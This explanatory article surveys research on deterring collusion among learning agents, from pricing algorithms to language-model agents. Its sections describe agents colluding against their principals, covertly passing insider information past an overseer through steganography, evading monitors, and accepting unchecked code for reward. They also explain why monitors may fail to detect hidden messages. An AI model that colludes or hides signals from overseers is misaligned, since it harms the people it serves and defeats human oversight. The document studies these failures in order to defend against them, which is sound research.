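# Deterrence-based defences against collusion among learning agents

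## What are learning agents, and what would it mean to deter them from colluding?

Deterrence-based defences against collusion leave learning agents worse off if they cooperate against the people they serve. Learning agents are artificial systems whose behaviour changes with the rewards they receive or with the record of their past interactions. One example is a program that adjusts a shop's prices according to the profit they bring, and another is a language model that negotiates for a company and keeps notes on earlier deals. When several such agents meet repeatedly, they can settle into cooperation that benefits them and harms somebody else, even though nobody programmed it. To deter this, whoever runs the system arranges penalties or disruptions so that an agent gets more reward by not colluding. Collusion remains possible under this approach, whereas other defences try to make it impossible.

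### Two sellers that learn to charge high prices

The standard example is a market with two sellers that each use an algorithm to set prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulates such a market. In each round, both agents post a price, customers buy one of the two products or neither, and each agent receives its profit as a reward. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Here the policy is a neural network that takes the two sellers' latest prices and returns a probability distribution, from which the agent draws its next price.

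Gradient training changes the network's parameters in small steps towards higher expected reward. A second network estimates the long-run profit from each price, and the training program shifts the policy towards prices with higher estimates, while keeping enough randomness for the agent to keep trying other prices. The agents exchange no messages. Each has access only to the posted prices and its own profits, and the objective contains no term for cooperation.

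Sellers can profit from keeping prices high because the game repeats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) gives two benchmark prices for this market, in which each product costs 1 to make. At 1.473 the sellers are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing only its own price. Their joint profit is highest at 1.925, the price a monopolist owning both products would charge. Under the demand formula, each seller earns about 0.22 per round at the equilibrium price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. If its rival charges 1.925, a seller can earn 0.41 for one round by dropping its price to about 1.66. But if the rival responds and both spend even one round at the equilibrium price, the undercutter loses 0.11 in that round, more than the 0.07 it gained by undercutting.

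Frick ran the simulation 100 times. Prices first fell towards the equilibrium and then climbed, and within 50,000 rounds every run had reached supracompetitive profits, that is, profits above those of competing sellers. Frick measures the result as a profit gain:

(average profit − equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − equilibrium profit)

The gain is scaled so that 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly. The runs ended with gains between 0.1 and 0.6, with a mean of about 0.3. On the figures above, that mean corresponds to a profit of roughly 0.26 per round, compared with 0.22 under competition. A deterrent has to outweigh this extra profit from colluding.

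The reason prices stay high is less clear. Frick switched off learning, forced one agent to undercut its rival for one round, and compared the agent's discounted profits with what it would have earned without the cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests because the rival's response cancelled the gain. In the rest it raised profits, though typically by only hundredths of a percent. So some pairs had learned to retaliate, while others charged high prices without any threat of retaliation.

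Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had earlier found high prices with Q-learning, a simpler method that keeps a table of the estimated value of each price in each situation. They attributed the prices to learned strategies that punish an undercut and then gradually return to cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents. They confirmed both the high prices and the price drop after an undercut, but dispute that the drop works as a deterrent. A forced price increase set off the same reaction. A one-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best available deviation, computed exactly against each rival with its strategy held fixed, raised profit by 17.5% on average, and the agents had never found it. Agents that miss a profitable way out of collusion may also keep colluding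 after a penalty has made it unprofitable, which is a problem for any defence that relies on their responding to incentives.

### Which cooperation counts as collusion

Collusion here means cooperation between agents that benefits them at the expense of a third party or against the instructions of their principals, the people or firms they act for. Coordination in itself is harmless and is often the reason for using several agents.

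The pricing agents collude in the sense that they harm a third party. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) define collusion as sustaining payoffs above the Nash level while a third party's welfare, summed over time, falls below what it would be in the Nash equilibrium. In the market above, moving from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price cuts the share of customers that each seller serves from 47% to 36%, and those who still buy pay almost a third more. Agents can also breach their instructions without harming any outsider. If one agent writes software, another reviews it, and the two learn to let all code through because approval earns both a reward, they work against the person who set up the review. This fits the definition in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* by Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), under which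 agents collude when their coordination departs from the rules that the system's designer intended.

Researchers disagree on whether collusion requires a threat. Under Sivachandran and Paleja's formal definition, the threat of retaliation must sustain the outcome. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes the case for distinguishing high prices from collusion, yet uses "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive price. The broader usage is more practical here because buyers pay the same whether or not a threat sustains the price. Neither usage determines what is illegal. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that collusion in law requires an agreement, so sellers who arrive at high prices without communicating are generally acting legally.

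Collusion without communication is called tacit, as with the two pricing agents. In covert collusion, agents communicate through signals that a monitor (a person or program that inspects the agents' messages, actions or results) does not recognise as communication. The usual technique is steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one. Motwani and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent inside information about a company and told it not to pass this on. The agent refused to give investment advice based on the information until they supplied a shared code that the overseer supposedly lacked. It then passed the information to the user in coded form. Ghaemi, in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, adds open cartels, in which language-model agents negotiate in plain words that a monitor can read. In covert collusion the monitor can inspect the messages but has no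 obvious reason to suspect them, and in tacit collusion it can inspect only prices and other outcomes.

Unplanned coordination also occurs outside simulated markets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documents unsanctioned messaging among supposedly isolated OpenAI agents.

### Elimination, punishment and denial

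Eliminating collusion means ensuring that it cannot occur, or cannot recur once stopped. Sivachandran and Paleja come close to this for one kind of collusion. They reduce an agent's reward by an amount that grows with the difference between its behaviour after a rival's defection and its behaviour after cooperation. For two-player games, and under stated assumptions, they prove that learning cannot settle on retaliation-based collusion if the deduction is large enough. The guarantee does not cover high prices that persist without retaliation, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would say that the agents in the standard example sustain high prices in this way.

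Deterrence removes the agents' incentive to collude but does not guarantee that they never will. The main reason to accept this weaker aim is a suspicion that adaptive agents will keep finding new signals as a monitor learns to read the old ones.

Deterrence can make collusion unprofitable by punishment, which attaches an expected penalty to it, or by denial, which removes its benefit. The European Commission used both in 2016, in cases that *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes. It punished a group of truck makers with a fine of 2.93 billion euros for a long-running price cartel. It used denial against container shipping companies that had been signalling future price rises through public announcements. The Commission did not fine them, but it made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions, so that each was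 less sure what the others would charge.

Both have counterparts among learning agents. Idowu and colleagues report an experiment by Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), who gave pricing agents a learning rule that penalised an agent whenever its price exceeded the market average. Collusion dropped sharply as the penalty increased, and was close to zero when the penalty was large. An example of denial is a reset that scrambles a shared code, so that a symbol no longer means the same thing to sender and receiver.

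Changing an agent's partner can work in a similar way. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured collusion on an index that is 0 at the equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price. When they paired frozen agents with agents from other training runs, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The effect wears off if learning continues, so an operator who relies on denial has to repeat it. When Calvano and colleagues rematched agents, profit gains fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered as the new partners adapted to each other.

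Punishment and denial also burden different agents. Punishment requires detecting collusion and identifying an agent to penalise, and a false alarm penalises an agent that behaved honestly. Denial can work without identifying a culprit, but it affects every agent, and a reset or a restriction on messages disrupts useful cooperation as well as collusion.

### From the economics of crime to learning agents

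The reasoning behind deterrence by punishment goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the probability and severity of punishment. On this view, a harsher penalty can offset a low chance of conviction. Becker also argued that the best amount of crime for a society is above zero, because past some point preventing one more offence costs more than the offence does.

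Cartel enforcement applies the same calculation to firms. Idowu and colleagues define sanctions as penalties that push the expected payoff from collusion below the payoff from compliance. Fines are the usual penalty, but authorities also punish individuals and restrict firms' future business. In an Australian price-fixing case, the former chief executives of two waste companies received personal fines and five-year bans on managing corporations. The World Bank bars firms that collude over its projects from further contracts for a period of years.

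Motwani and colleagues brought the question of incentives to language-model agents in 2024, and their first result was a warning. Suppose that agents reach their goal better by colluding, and that they suffer a punishment only when caught. Say the gain is worth 2 and the punishment 5. Honest work then adds nothing, open collusion comes out at −3, and collusion that stays secret comes out at +2. A penalty for visible collusion alone makes concealment the best policy, with no need for any intention to deceive. (The ranking of honest work above open collusion holds only if the punishment exceeds the gain, a condition that Motwani and colleagues leave unstated.)

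They propose a monitor that penalises the hidden signalling itself. In their setting, agents already have private channels for legitimate communication, and steganography carries less information than plain messages, so finding it is good reason to assume the agents are attempting evasion. They say the monitor could "in principle" discourage agents from hiding messages if the agents know about the penalty. But the monitor still has to detect the messages, which the most secure forms of steganography are designed to prevent.

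In January 2026, Idowu and colleagues described the defences people use against collusion, of which sanctions are only one, and proposed a counterpart to each for AI agents.

| Mechanism | Among firms and officials | Proposed for AI agents | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, exclusion from contracts, prison | Deductions from reward, loss of tools or memory, exclusion from the network | Tracing a joint outcome to one agent |
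| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first firm to confess, rewards for informants | Immunity for the first agent to report, dedicated reporting agents | False reports |
| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical screening of bids and prices | Message and action logs, overseer agents, random audits | Similar training can look like coordination |
| Market design | Sealed bids, limits on published price information | Restricted messages, delayed feedback, changing partners | Loss of useful cooperation |
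| Governance | Independent observers, staff rotation | Staged deployment, rotation of models, shutdown by a human operator | Too many interactions for human review |

The analogy with human enforcement is weakest where enforcement depends on an offender whose identity is stable. A company cannot easily shed its record, but a developer can alter an agent's parameters by 1% and redeploy it under a new name, and Idowu and colleagues see no agreed point at which the altered agent becomes a different one. They also note that whether coordination is harmful depends on context, and that in a new application nobody may know what honest competition would look like. Sanctions that are too broad would then suppress cooperation that the system's owners want. The paper cites experiments by others but tests none of its own proposals. It also treats the five mechanisms largely separately, although one can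 interfere with another. For example, restricting messages can make it harder for an agent to report its partners.

*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Liu, March 2026) aims to raise the cost of covert protocols "above the threshold of rational benefit". Liu rejects permanent elimination as a goal because agents under gradient training keep adapting. The proposed defence combines punishment, a period of sharply reduced rewards, with denial, which resets the agents' shared code. Liu expresses the aim as an inequality in which agents expect to earn less from colluding, after penalties and lost rewards, than they would without colluding. Liu describes this as a target for calibration, not a theoretical guarantee, and used preliminary trials to set the low-reward period at 15 rounds.

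## Why might covert collusion be impossible to eliminate for good?

Four claims support the argument that nobody can permanently eliminate collusion among agents that keep adapting. First, as long as collusion raises reward, agents can relearn it in further training after an operator has removed it. Second, agents learn to satisfy a fixed monitor as they would any other training condition. Third, some hidden messages leave too little trace for any monitor that only reads messages to detect them. Fourth, collusion can outlast the incentive that produced it. Much of the support for these claims is theoretical. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), most earlier research on AI collusion was speculative or showed collusion only in simple settings, and few papers proposed ways to reduce it.

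### Collusion can return while it still pays

Retraining two pricing agents until they compete does not remove their incentive to collude. If they return to the market with profit as their reward, they still earn more at high prices than at competitive ones, and gradient training still moves them towards whatever earns more. If an operator reset one of Frick's pairs of agents to its starting parameters and repeated the training, prices would probably climb above the competitive level again, as they did in every run.

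Collusion is still not certain to return. The agents have to try enough different actions to discover it, and they have to do so together, since a seller that raises its price alone loses customers. Coordinating is harder when the collusion is covert, because a signal is worthless until a partner responds to it. Copies of the same language model can coordinate more easily because they share everything they learned in training. Motwani and colleagues asked pairs of GPT-4 copies to settle on the same encoding scheme without communicating. The copies agreed on a simple scheme in up to 56% of trials and on a complex one in no more than 20%.

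Training can also fail to find profitable behaviour. Only 124 of the 2,048 pricing agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined were playing the best response to their rival. A learning method that fails to find a profitable way out of collusion could also fail to find a way back in. Collusion between pricing agents also proved fragile when researchers re-paired the agents and it collapsed. The argument therefore supports the claim that collusion can return while it is profitable, but not that it must return.

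### Training against a monitor

Motwani and colleagues compared payoffs and showed that penalising only visible collusion makes concealment the best policy. Training can lead agents to that policy gradually. Each time the monitor flags an episode, the operator lowers the agents' reward, which makes the flagged behaviour less likely. The agents can avoid the penalty by ceasing to collude or by colluding in a way that the monitor does not flag. Unflagged collusion keeps the gain, so training favours it if the agents come across it.

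*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents that discuss their strategy openly are the easiest to catch, by monitoring their messages, but warns that training agents to avoid the monitor's alarms encourages them to collude through hidden signals or without communicating at all. As a real-world parallel to collusion without communication, it cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations with one or two local competitors, whose margins rose by roughly 36% after they adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit channel for communication, so there would have been no messages to monitor.

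The warning applies to monitors whose verdicts feed back into the agents' rewards. An operator can avoid most of this pressure by keeping the verdicts out of training and sending them only to human investigators. An operator who relies on deterrence by punishment cannot do this, because the penalty has to reach the agents to change what they do.

How fast agents would learn to evade a monitor is unknown. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an experiment to measure this. A detector looks for statistical signs of hidden coordination in agents' messages, timing and use of tools, while simulated colluders revise their signals in response to its scores. The colluders know how the detector works but not which honest episodes were used to set its alarm threshold. Ghanem proposes measuring robustness by half-life, the round at which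 detection accuracy has fallen halfway from its initial level to chance. The paper's result tables contain only placeholders, so it does not yet report a half-life.

Tests against adaptive opponents are also rare in the wider field. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found that most security evaluations use a fixed attack and leave out how often the defence flags legitimate behaviour. These arguments show that a monitor which worked at first may stop working, but not that agents would keep evading it if the operator kept updating it.

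### Limits on what a monitor can detect

Motwani and colleagues consider an unusually powerful monitor that can change an agent's parameters to stop it from passing on a secret. Their Theorem 2 states that suppressing steganography through black-box optimisation, which judges the agent by its outputs, is generally intractable if the agents' common knowledge is large or unknown. Common knowledge is what both agents know, know that the other knows, and so on.

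The proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let s be the secret, u the agent's output and K the knowledge it shares with the receiver. The obvious approach is to train the agent until I(u; s), the information that its output gives about the secret, is close to zero. But the receiver interprets the output with the help of K, and so learns I(u; s | K). If the secret is independent of the shared knowledge, then

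I(u; s) ≤ I(u; s | K)

Training can therefore bring the left side to zero while the right side remains large. Anyone without K then sees no relation between the message and the secret, but the partner can still recover the secret from the message. To prevent this, the monitor would have to minimise the right side, which requires knowing K or searching through every possible K, and the number of possibilities can grow exponentially. In some cases even knowing the shared part is not enough, because the receiver also holds a private key.

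This does not prove that covert collusion cannot be eliminated. Motwani and colleagues do not formally define "generally intractable", and their proof describes cases in which the search is hopeless but does not show how common those cases are. The proof also assumes that the agents can exploit their shared knowledge. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 agents got a hidden message past an overseer in about 26% of attempts. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk from models of that time. But this skill rose with model size, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

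Their Theorem 1, by contrast, states that a monitor can detect steganography with a "grounding function", which takes a message and the receiver's prior knowledge and returns what the receiver knows afterwards. The monitor applies the function once with the receiver's full knowledge and once with all knowledge of hidden codes removed. If the results are the same, the receiver extracted nothing hidden. This test is hard to apply to a language model because its knowledge is implicit in its parameters, and nobody can list that knowledge or cleanly remove part of it. Both theorems therefore depend on how much the monitor knows about what the agents know.

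A monitor can also paraphrase messages before delivering them, which destroys any signal in the choice of words. To analyse this, Motwani and colleagues model an agent as first choosing a meaning and then putting it into words. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and replaces the words. Theorem 4 then bounds the capacity C of the hidden channel:

C ≤ H(h(x))

Here x is the agent's input, h(x) is the meaning it chooses, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how much choice the agent has. An agent that chooses among four equally likely meanings can pass on at most two hidden bits per message, and an agent whose task allows only one meaning can pass on none.

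The theorem gives only an upper bound, which a capacity of zero would also satisfy, so it does not prove that a usable channel remains after paraphrasing. The argument that one does remain is separate and informal. In most tasks, agents have some freedom over what to say and in what order, and a monitor that overrides those choices may disrupt the work. Motwani and colleagues expect real agents to fall short of the bound on average, partly because the same words can have several meanings. The theorem is arguably more useful to the defender, since restricting what agents can say lowers the bound. For this reason, Chu's recommended defences include making agents use structured messages.

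Ghanem derives a limit on detection itself from standard statistics. The monitor sees only traces such as messages and timing, and has to decide whether they come from honest or colluding agents. Let p be the detection probability, a the false-alarm rate, and ε the relative entropy between honest and colluding traces, which measures how much they differ statistically. Every possible test then satisfies

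p ≤ a + √(ε/2)

If ε is 0.005, a monitor that flags 1% of honest behaviour can catch at most 6% of collusion. Under Ghanem's assumptions, that maximum falls to 3.5% if the monitor sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages. Weak detection raises the penalty needed to make collusion unprofitable.

Colluding agents face a trade-off between keeping ε small and sending more information, because sending more per round generally makes their traces more unusual. Ghanem infers that there is a threshold rate below which detection is no better than chance and above which it becomes feasible. This threshold has not been measured, and the tasks in the proposed experiment require only one to three hidden bits per round. However, the monitor can benefit from evidence that accumulates over many rounds. If 100 independent rounds each contribute 0.005 to ε, the total is 0.5, and the upper limit for a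 test rises from a + 0.005 on a single round to a + 0.5 on the whole record. Evidence would never accumulate only if the traces matched honest ones exactly, which is what the most secure forms of steganography aim to achieve.

The bound also does not cover monitors that interfere with messages or inspect a model's internal computations. Chu reports that one internal method identified familiar kinds of collusion perfectly but did substantially worse on unfamiliar ones. Chu calls general detection of hidden collusion a fundamental open problem. All these limits concern messages, so if hidden coordination raises prices, the prices remain visible.

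### Collusion that outlasts its reward

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what keeps collusion going once it has formed, using a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two language-model agents each check a piece of code and then accept or reject the other's work. The rules let an agent accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but the agents can exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, so the only way to comply is to reject. However, an agent earns 10 points for each correct judgement of its partner's work, and the work is usually sound, so accepting usually earns points. An episode counts as collusive when both agents accept. In this game the agents break the rules openly, without hidden signals.

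Cahyono had pairs of agents running the same model play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved their history. This produced 15 histories for each of three models. Cahyono then resumed play from each history several times under different conditions, usually for five episodes, which allowed each pair to be compared with itself. The table shows the share of episodes in which both agents accepted.

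| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
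| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate pairs, never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour. Once started, collusion continued without the reward, even when each episode opened with a notice that rewards had ended. The notice seemed to reduce collusion in GPT-6-Luna, but only 8 of its 15 pairs colluded less than before. The 10-point penalty had little effect unless a message named the violation. This was a mild test of deterrence, because the penalty only cancels what a correct acceptance earns and the agents had only four episodes to react.

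The agents' memory sustained the collusion. Cahyono deleted one part of it at a time: the past messages, the private reflections, or the reasons given with each verdict. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part, and stopped only when GPT-6-Luna lost its past messages. In a small pilot with the same model, collusion lasted only as long as the agents could remember rewarded episodes. A partial memory reset may therefore leave collusion in place.

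After the reward had ended, replacing one agent stopped joint acceptance because the newcomer always rejected. The agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. While the reward continued, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, 15 of 15 for DeepSeek and 13 of 15 for Gemini. It also returned in most runs where the newcomer was a different model. Similarly, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences in model size alone do little to deter collusion.

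Cahyono also wiped both memories while the reward continued, which tests whether collusion returns after complete removal. Within five episodes it had formed again in 2 of 15 runs for GPT-6-Luna, all 15 for DeepSeek and 4 of 15 for Gemini. This supports the claim that collusion can return while it is rewarded, though the speed varied widely between models. It is not evidence about gradient training, because the models' parameters never changed. The agents learned only through the record they carried between episodes, so Cahyono could erase everything they had learned. An agent trained by gradients has no separate record of this kind to delete.

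Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faults in the work of one agent in each pair. The partners accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek and in 2 of 45 for Gemini, about as rarely as agents with no memory of colluding. Repairing the cause ended the collusion at once, without erasing anything and without a monitor or a penalty.

An operator can remove the cause of collusion only if it is known and can be fixed. Cahyono's game had an identifiable flaw, a rule that nobody could follow, and Cahyono accepts that relying on summaries was a reasonable response to it. In a pricing market, agents collude because high prices earn more, and removing that cause means changing the market or the agents' reward. Cahyono's experiment also covers only one game and only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes.

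### Learning rules that exclude collusion

One argument against impossibility is a mathematical proof in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) that a class of learning rules cannot sustain high prices in the standard pricing market. The paper calls an action x empirically dominated if some other action y would have earned more in almost every round so far, meaning that x did at least as well as y in at most δt of the first t rounds, where δ is a tolerance. A domination-avoiding agent learns to almost never choose such actions. For any positive frequency, however small, there is a tolerance at which the agent eventually chooses dominated actions no more often than that.

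Suppose the monopoly price of 1.925 is the highest price available. A seller then earns more at 1.66 than at 1.925 whatever its rival charges, so both agents learn to avoid 1.925 and, for the same reason, every other price above 1.66. Once they have, about 1.55 earns more than 1.66 against every price the rival still regularly charges, and then about 1.51 earns more than 1.55. This continues down to the equilibrium price of 1.473. The agents also learn to avoid prices that are too low, for similar reasons. If neighbouring prices on the list are at most d apart, the agents end up within 2d of the equilibrium price in almost every round.

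The guarantee requires two identical sellers, a finite list of prices that spans the equilibrium, the standard demand formula, and domination-avoiding agents on both sides. It describes long-run behaviour and puts no limit on how long the agents take to reach it. The underlying theorem is broader and covers any finite game with any number of players. In these games, domination-avoiding agents almost entirely stop using the actions removed by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions.

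Several standard algorithms belong to the class, and an agent remains in it if it runs a separate copy of such an algorithm for each of finitely many situations. An agent can therefore remember its rival's last price and still be unable to collude. It would follow that a finite set of hidden signals cannot keep prices high either. Each signal is another situation for the agent to respond to, and undercutting a high price is profitable in all of them. The theorem does not protect against collusion where passing on a secret is itself the harm.

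Nisan and Zerah also show that agents can sustain arbitrarily high prices even when they meet a more familiar condition, that their average external regret falls to zero. An agent's external regret is how much more it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. The proof uses a market in which production is free, customers must buy from one of two sellers, and the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in about 99% of rounds and 1,000 in the rest, always matching each other's price. Each then earns an average of 9.90 per round, compared with 1 under competition. The best fixed price against this pattern is about 993, which would earn only 9.82, so neither seller has any regret.

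The problem shows up under a stricter standard, internal regret, which measures how much more an agent would have earned by replacing one particular price with another every time it charged that price. In the example, a seller that switched to 8 whenever it charged 10 would earn about 7 in those rounds instead of 5. Agents that minimise internal regret are always domination-avoiding and so cannot collude in the standard market. The result on external regret proves only that such high prices are possible. When Nisan and Zerah simulated two common algorithms of this type in the standard market for a million rounds, prices settled at the competitive level.

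### What designers give up

Requiring agents to be domination-avoiding takes away their foresight, because they cannot keep choosing an action that almost always earns less now, even if it leads to higher rewards later. Q-learning agents can, because they count expected future rewards, which Nisan and Zerah identify as the reason they can collude. But many useful tasks also require accepting a loss at first. A seller might cut its price to win customers who will come back, and an assistant might spend time checking a plan before acting on it.

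Avoiding dominated actions can also prevent useful cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, and domination-avoiding agents almost never choose it, however often they meet. This is desirable when the players are competing sellers but harmful when they are supposed to work as a team.

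Such a rule is also difficult to impose. The proof assumes that every agent in the market follows it, and Nisan and Zerah cite earlier work in which high prices arose when only one side minimised regret. An operator that controls all the agents could choose their learning rule, but a firm whose agents deal with other firms' agents could not choose the rule for all of them. There is also no proof that language-model agents belong to the class of learners that the result covers. Nisan and Zerah think that "sufficiently clever" agents in general can collude, because such agents will not meet the definition.

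For agents with a restricted learning rule, in a game whose payoffs are known, a guarantee against collusion is possible and in one case proven. None of the results discussed here guarantees that agents free to plan, communicate and keep adapting will not collude, and the limits on detection make it unlikely that monitoring alone could. Deterrence is meant for these unrestricted agents. The foresight that allows them to collude could also lead them to take a future penalty into account.

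## When does a penalty make collusion unprofitable?

An agent that takes future rewards into account will stop colluding if the penalties it expects outweigh its gains. A simple repeated game shows how large the penalty has to be. Two agents play an unlimited number of rounds. In each round, each agent earns 0 if they compete and the collusive gain g if they collude. A monitor detects each round of collusion with probability p, independently of earlier rounds. When it does, each agent immediately loses the penalty F, and the two compete in every later round. The discount factor D, between 0 and 1, is the present value of a reward of 1 in the next round.

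The model assumes that agents know g, p and F and choose whatever has the highest expected value. This makes them risk-neutral, meaning that they are indifferent between a certain loss of 3 and a 5% chance of losing 60. Trained agents may not meet these assumptions, so the results only show what would deter agents that do.

### The break-even penalty

Let V be the expected value of colluding from now on. An agent earns g this round, expects to lose pF, and continues colluding with probability 1 − p:

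V = g − pF + D(1 − p)V

Solving for V gives

V = (g − pF) / (1 − D(1 − p))

The denominator is always positive, so V is positive only if g is greater than pF. Collusion is therefore unprofitable when F exceeds g/p.

Suppose that g is 3, p is 0.05 and D is 0.95. If nobody detected the collusion, it would be worth 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60. If detection ends the collusion but brings no penalty, it is worth 3/0.0975, or about 31, which is roughly half as much but still profitable. Collusion becomes unprofitable only when F exceeds 60.

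The discount factor does not affect this threshold because every round of collusion carries the same certain gain of 3 and the same 1-in-20 chance of losing F. If the agent expects to lose from colluding in one round, it expects to lose in every round, however much it values future rewards. The discount factor matters only when the penalty is delayed. If the penalty arrives k rounds after detection, the break-even penalty is g/(pDᵏ), which is about 63 for a delay of one round and 167 for a delay of 20.

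For human cartels, *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005) cites an estimate that a price-fixing cartel in the United States had about a 15% chance of being indicted in any year. If every indictment led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed almost seven years of collusive profit to make collusion unprofitable. Harrington assumes that detection ends collusion for good, but notes that 14% of the firms indicted between 1962 and 1980 were repeat offenders. If agents resume colluding straight after a penalty, V becomes (g − pF)/(1 − D), and the break-even penalty is still g/p.

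The agent must also be able to lose as much as F. An agent with no assets can lose at most its future earnings, which an operator can take away by excluding it from the market. In the standard pricing market, a seller gains about 0.115 per round from charging the monopoly price, so the break-even penalty is 2.3 at a detection probability of 5%. Exclusion takes away the seller's competitive profit of 0.22 in every later round. This loss has a present value of about 4.2, which exceeds the break-even penalty. At a detection probability of 2%, the break-even penalty rises to 5.7, so exclusion is not a large enough penalty.

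### When colluders betray each other

Collusion can also fail while it is still profitable, because each agent may gain more by betraying the other. Colluding firms cannot enforce their agreement in court, as Spagnolo explains in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, so each member must find it worthwhile to keep to the agreement. A cartel therefore needs joining to be profitable and loyalty to be more profitable than cheating, and removing either condition deters it.

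The classic way to keep partners loyal is the trigger strategy that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute to the economist James Friedman. Each agent cooperates until somebody defects, after which everyone competes forever. Let b be what a betrayer earns in the round of betrayal, beyond what it would earn by competing. Assume that its partner always notices, and that the betrayer escapes that round's fine because it is no longer colluding. Betrayal is then worth b now and nothing later, so collusion breaks down when

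(g − pF) / (1 − D(1 − p)) < b

If b is 5, the agents in the example stay loyal when there is no penalty, since 31 is more than 5. Collusion becomes unstable once F exceeds 50.25. When F is between 50.25 and 60, both agents would profit from colluding, but neither can rely on the other to stay loyal.

The threshold assumes that an agent who betrays the others avoids the fine for that round. If the operator can still fine the betrayer, betrayal is less attractive and the threshold rises to 55.7. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) makes the same assumption in its model of reviewers who exchange favourable reviews, where a reviewer who breaks the deal does not risk a sanction for an inflated review.

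Unlike the break-even penalty, the stability threshold depends on how patient the agents are. If the agents in the example value the next round half as much as this one (D = 0.5), a penalty above 7.5 is enough. As D approaches 1, the threshold rises to 55. The threat of betrayal therefore reduces the required penalty only slightly for patient agents.

Colluders can also punish each other more harshly than by competing. Sivachandran and Paleja describe a general scheme by the economist Dilip Abreu called a simple penal code. The players agree on a path of play and on a separate punishment path for each player. If one player alone departs from the current path, everyone switches to that player's punishment path, and anyone who refuses to carry out a punishment is punished next. The code is stable if, at every point, a player would gain no more from deviating than they would lose from the punishment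 that follows.

Colluders in a pricing market could punish a betrayer harshly by setting prices below the competitive level for a period. Let L be the betrayer's total loss from the next round onwards, compared with competing. Collusion then breaks down when V falls below b − DL. If L is above about 5.3 in the example, betrayal is never profitable and the operator needs the full break-even penalty of 60. An operator who does not know how colluders would punish each other should therefore not rely on the lower threshold.

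Betrayal is more tempting when partners may not notice it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* analyses sellers who notice a rival's price cut only some of the time. If partners notice half of all betrayals, a penalty above 41.4 makes the collusion in the example unstable. Hiding agents' actions from one another could therefore help, though perhaps not much. Sivachandran and Paleja cite an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which imperfect observation of rivals weakened collusion between pricing agents only modestly.

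Monitoring can also weaken the punishments that cartel members use against cheats. *Some implications of antitrust laws for cartel pricing* (Harrington, 2003) assumes that a cartel is detected if and only if the average price changes by more than a set amount in one period. After a member cheats, the others would like to drop straight to the competitive price, but such a large change would expose the cartel. They therefore lower prices in small steps, and the cheat earns extra profit during the decline. If the sellers' products are similar enough and the fine is severe enough, this milder punishment reduces the highest price that the cartel can sustain, even though the cartel is never detected. In the numerical example, an extra profit of 2 for the cheat during the decline would lower the stability threshold from 50.25 to about 46.

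Spagnolo argues that authorities can get cartel members to betray each other much more easily than they can make cartels unprofitable, particularly by offering immunity to a member that reports its partners. *Optimal Fines in the Era of Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Buccirossi) concludes that earlier simulations ignored this effect and so grossly overstated the smallest fine likely to deter cartels.

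The stability condition matters only where fear of punishment keeps agents from defecting. Learning agents can also charge high prices for other reasons. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe one, called spontaneous coupling, in which agents that learn together make correlated errors in estimating the value of each price. The break-even penalty is the same however agents sustain the collusion, but they must still respond to the penalty for it to deter them.

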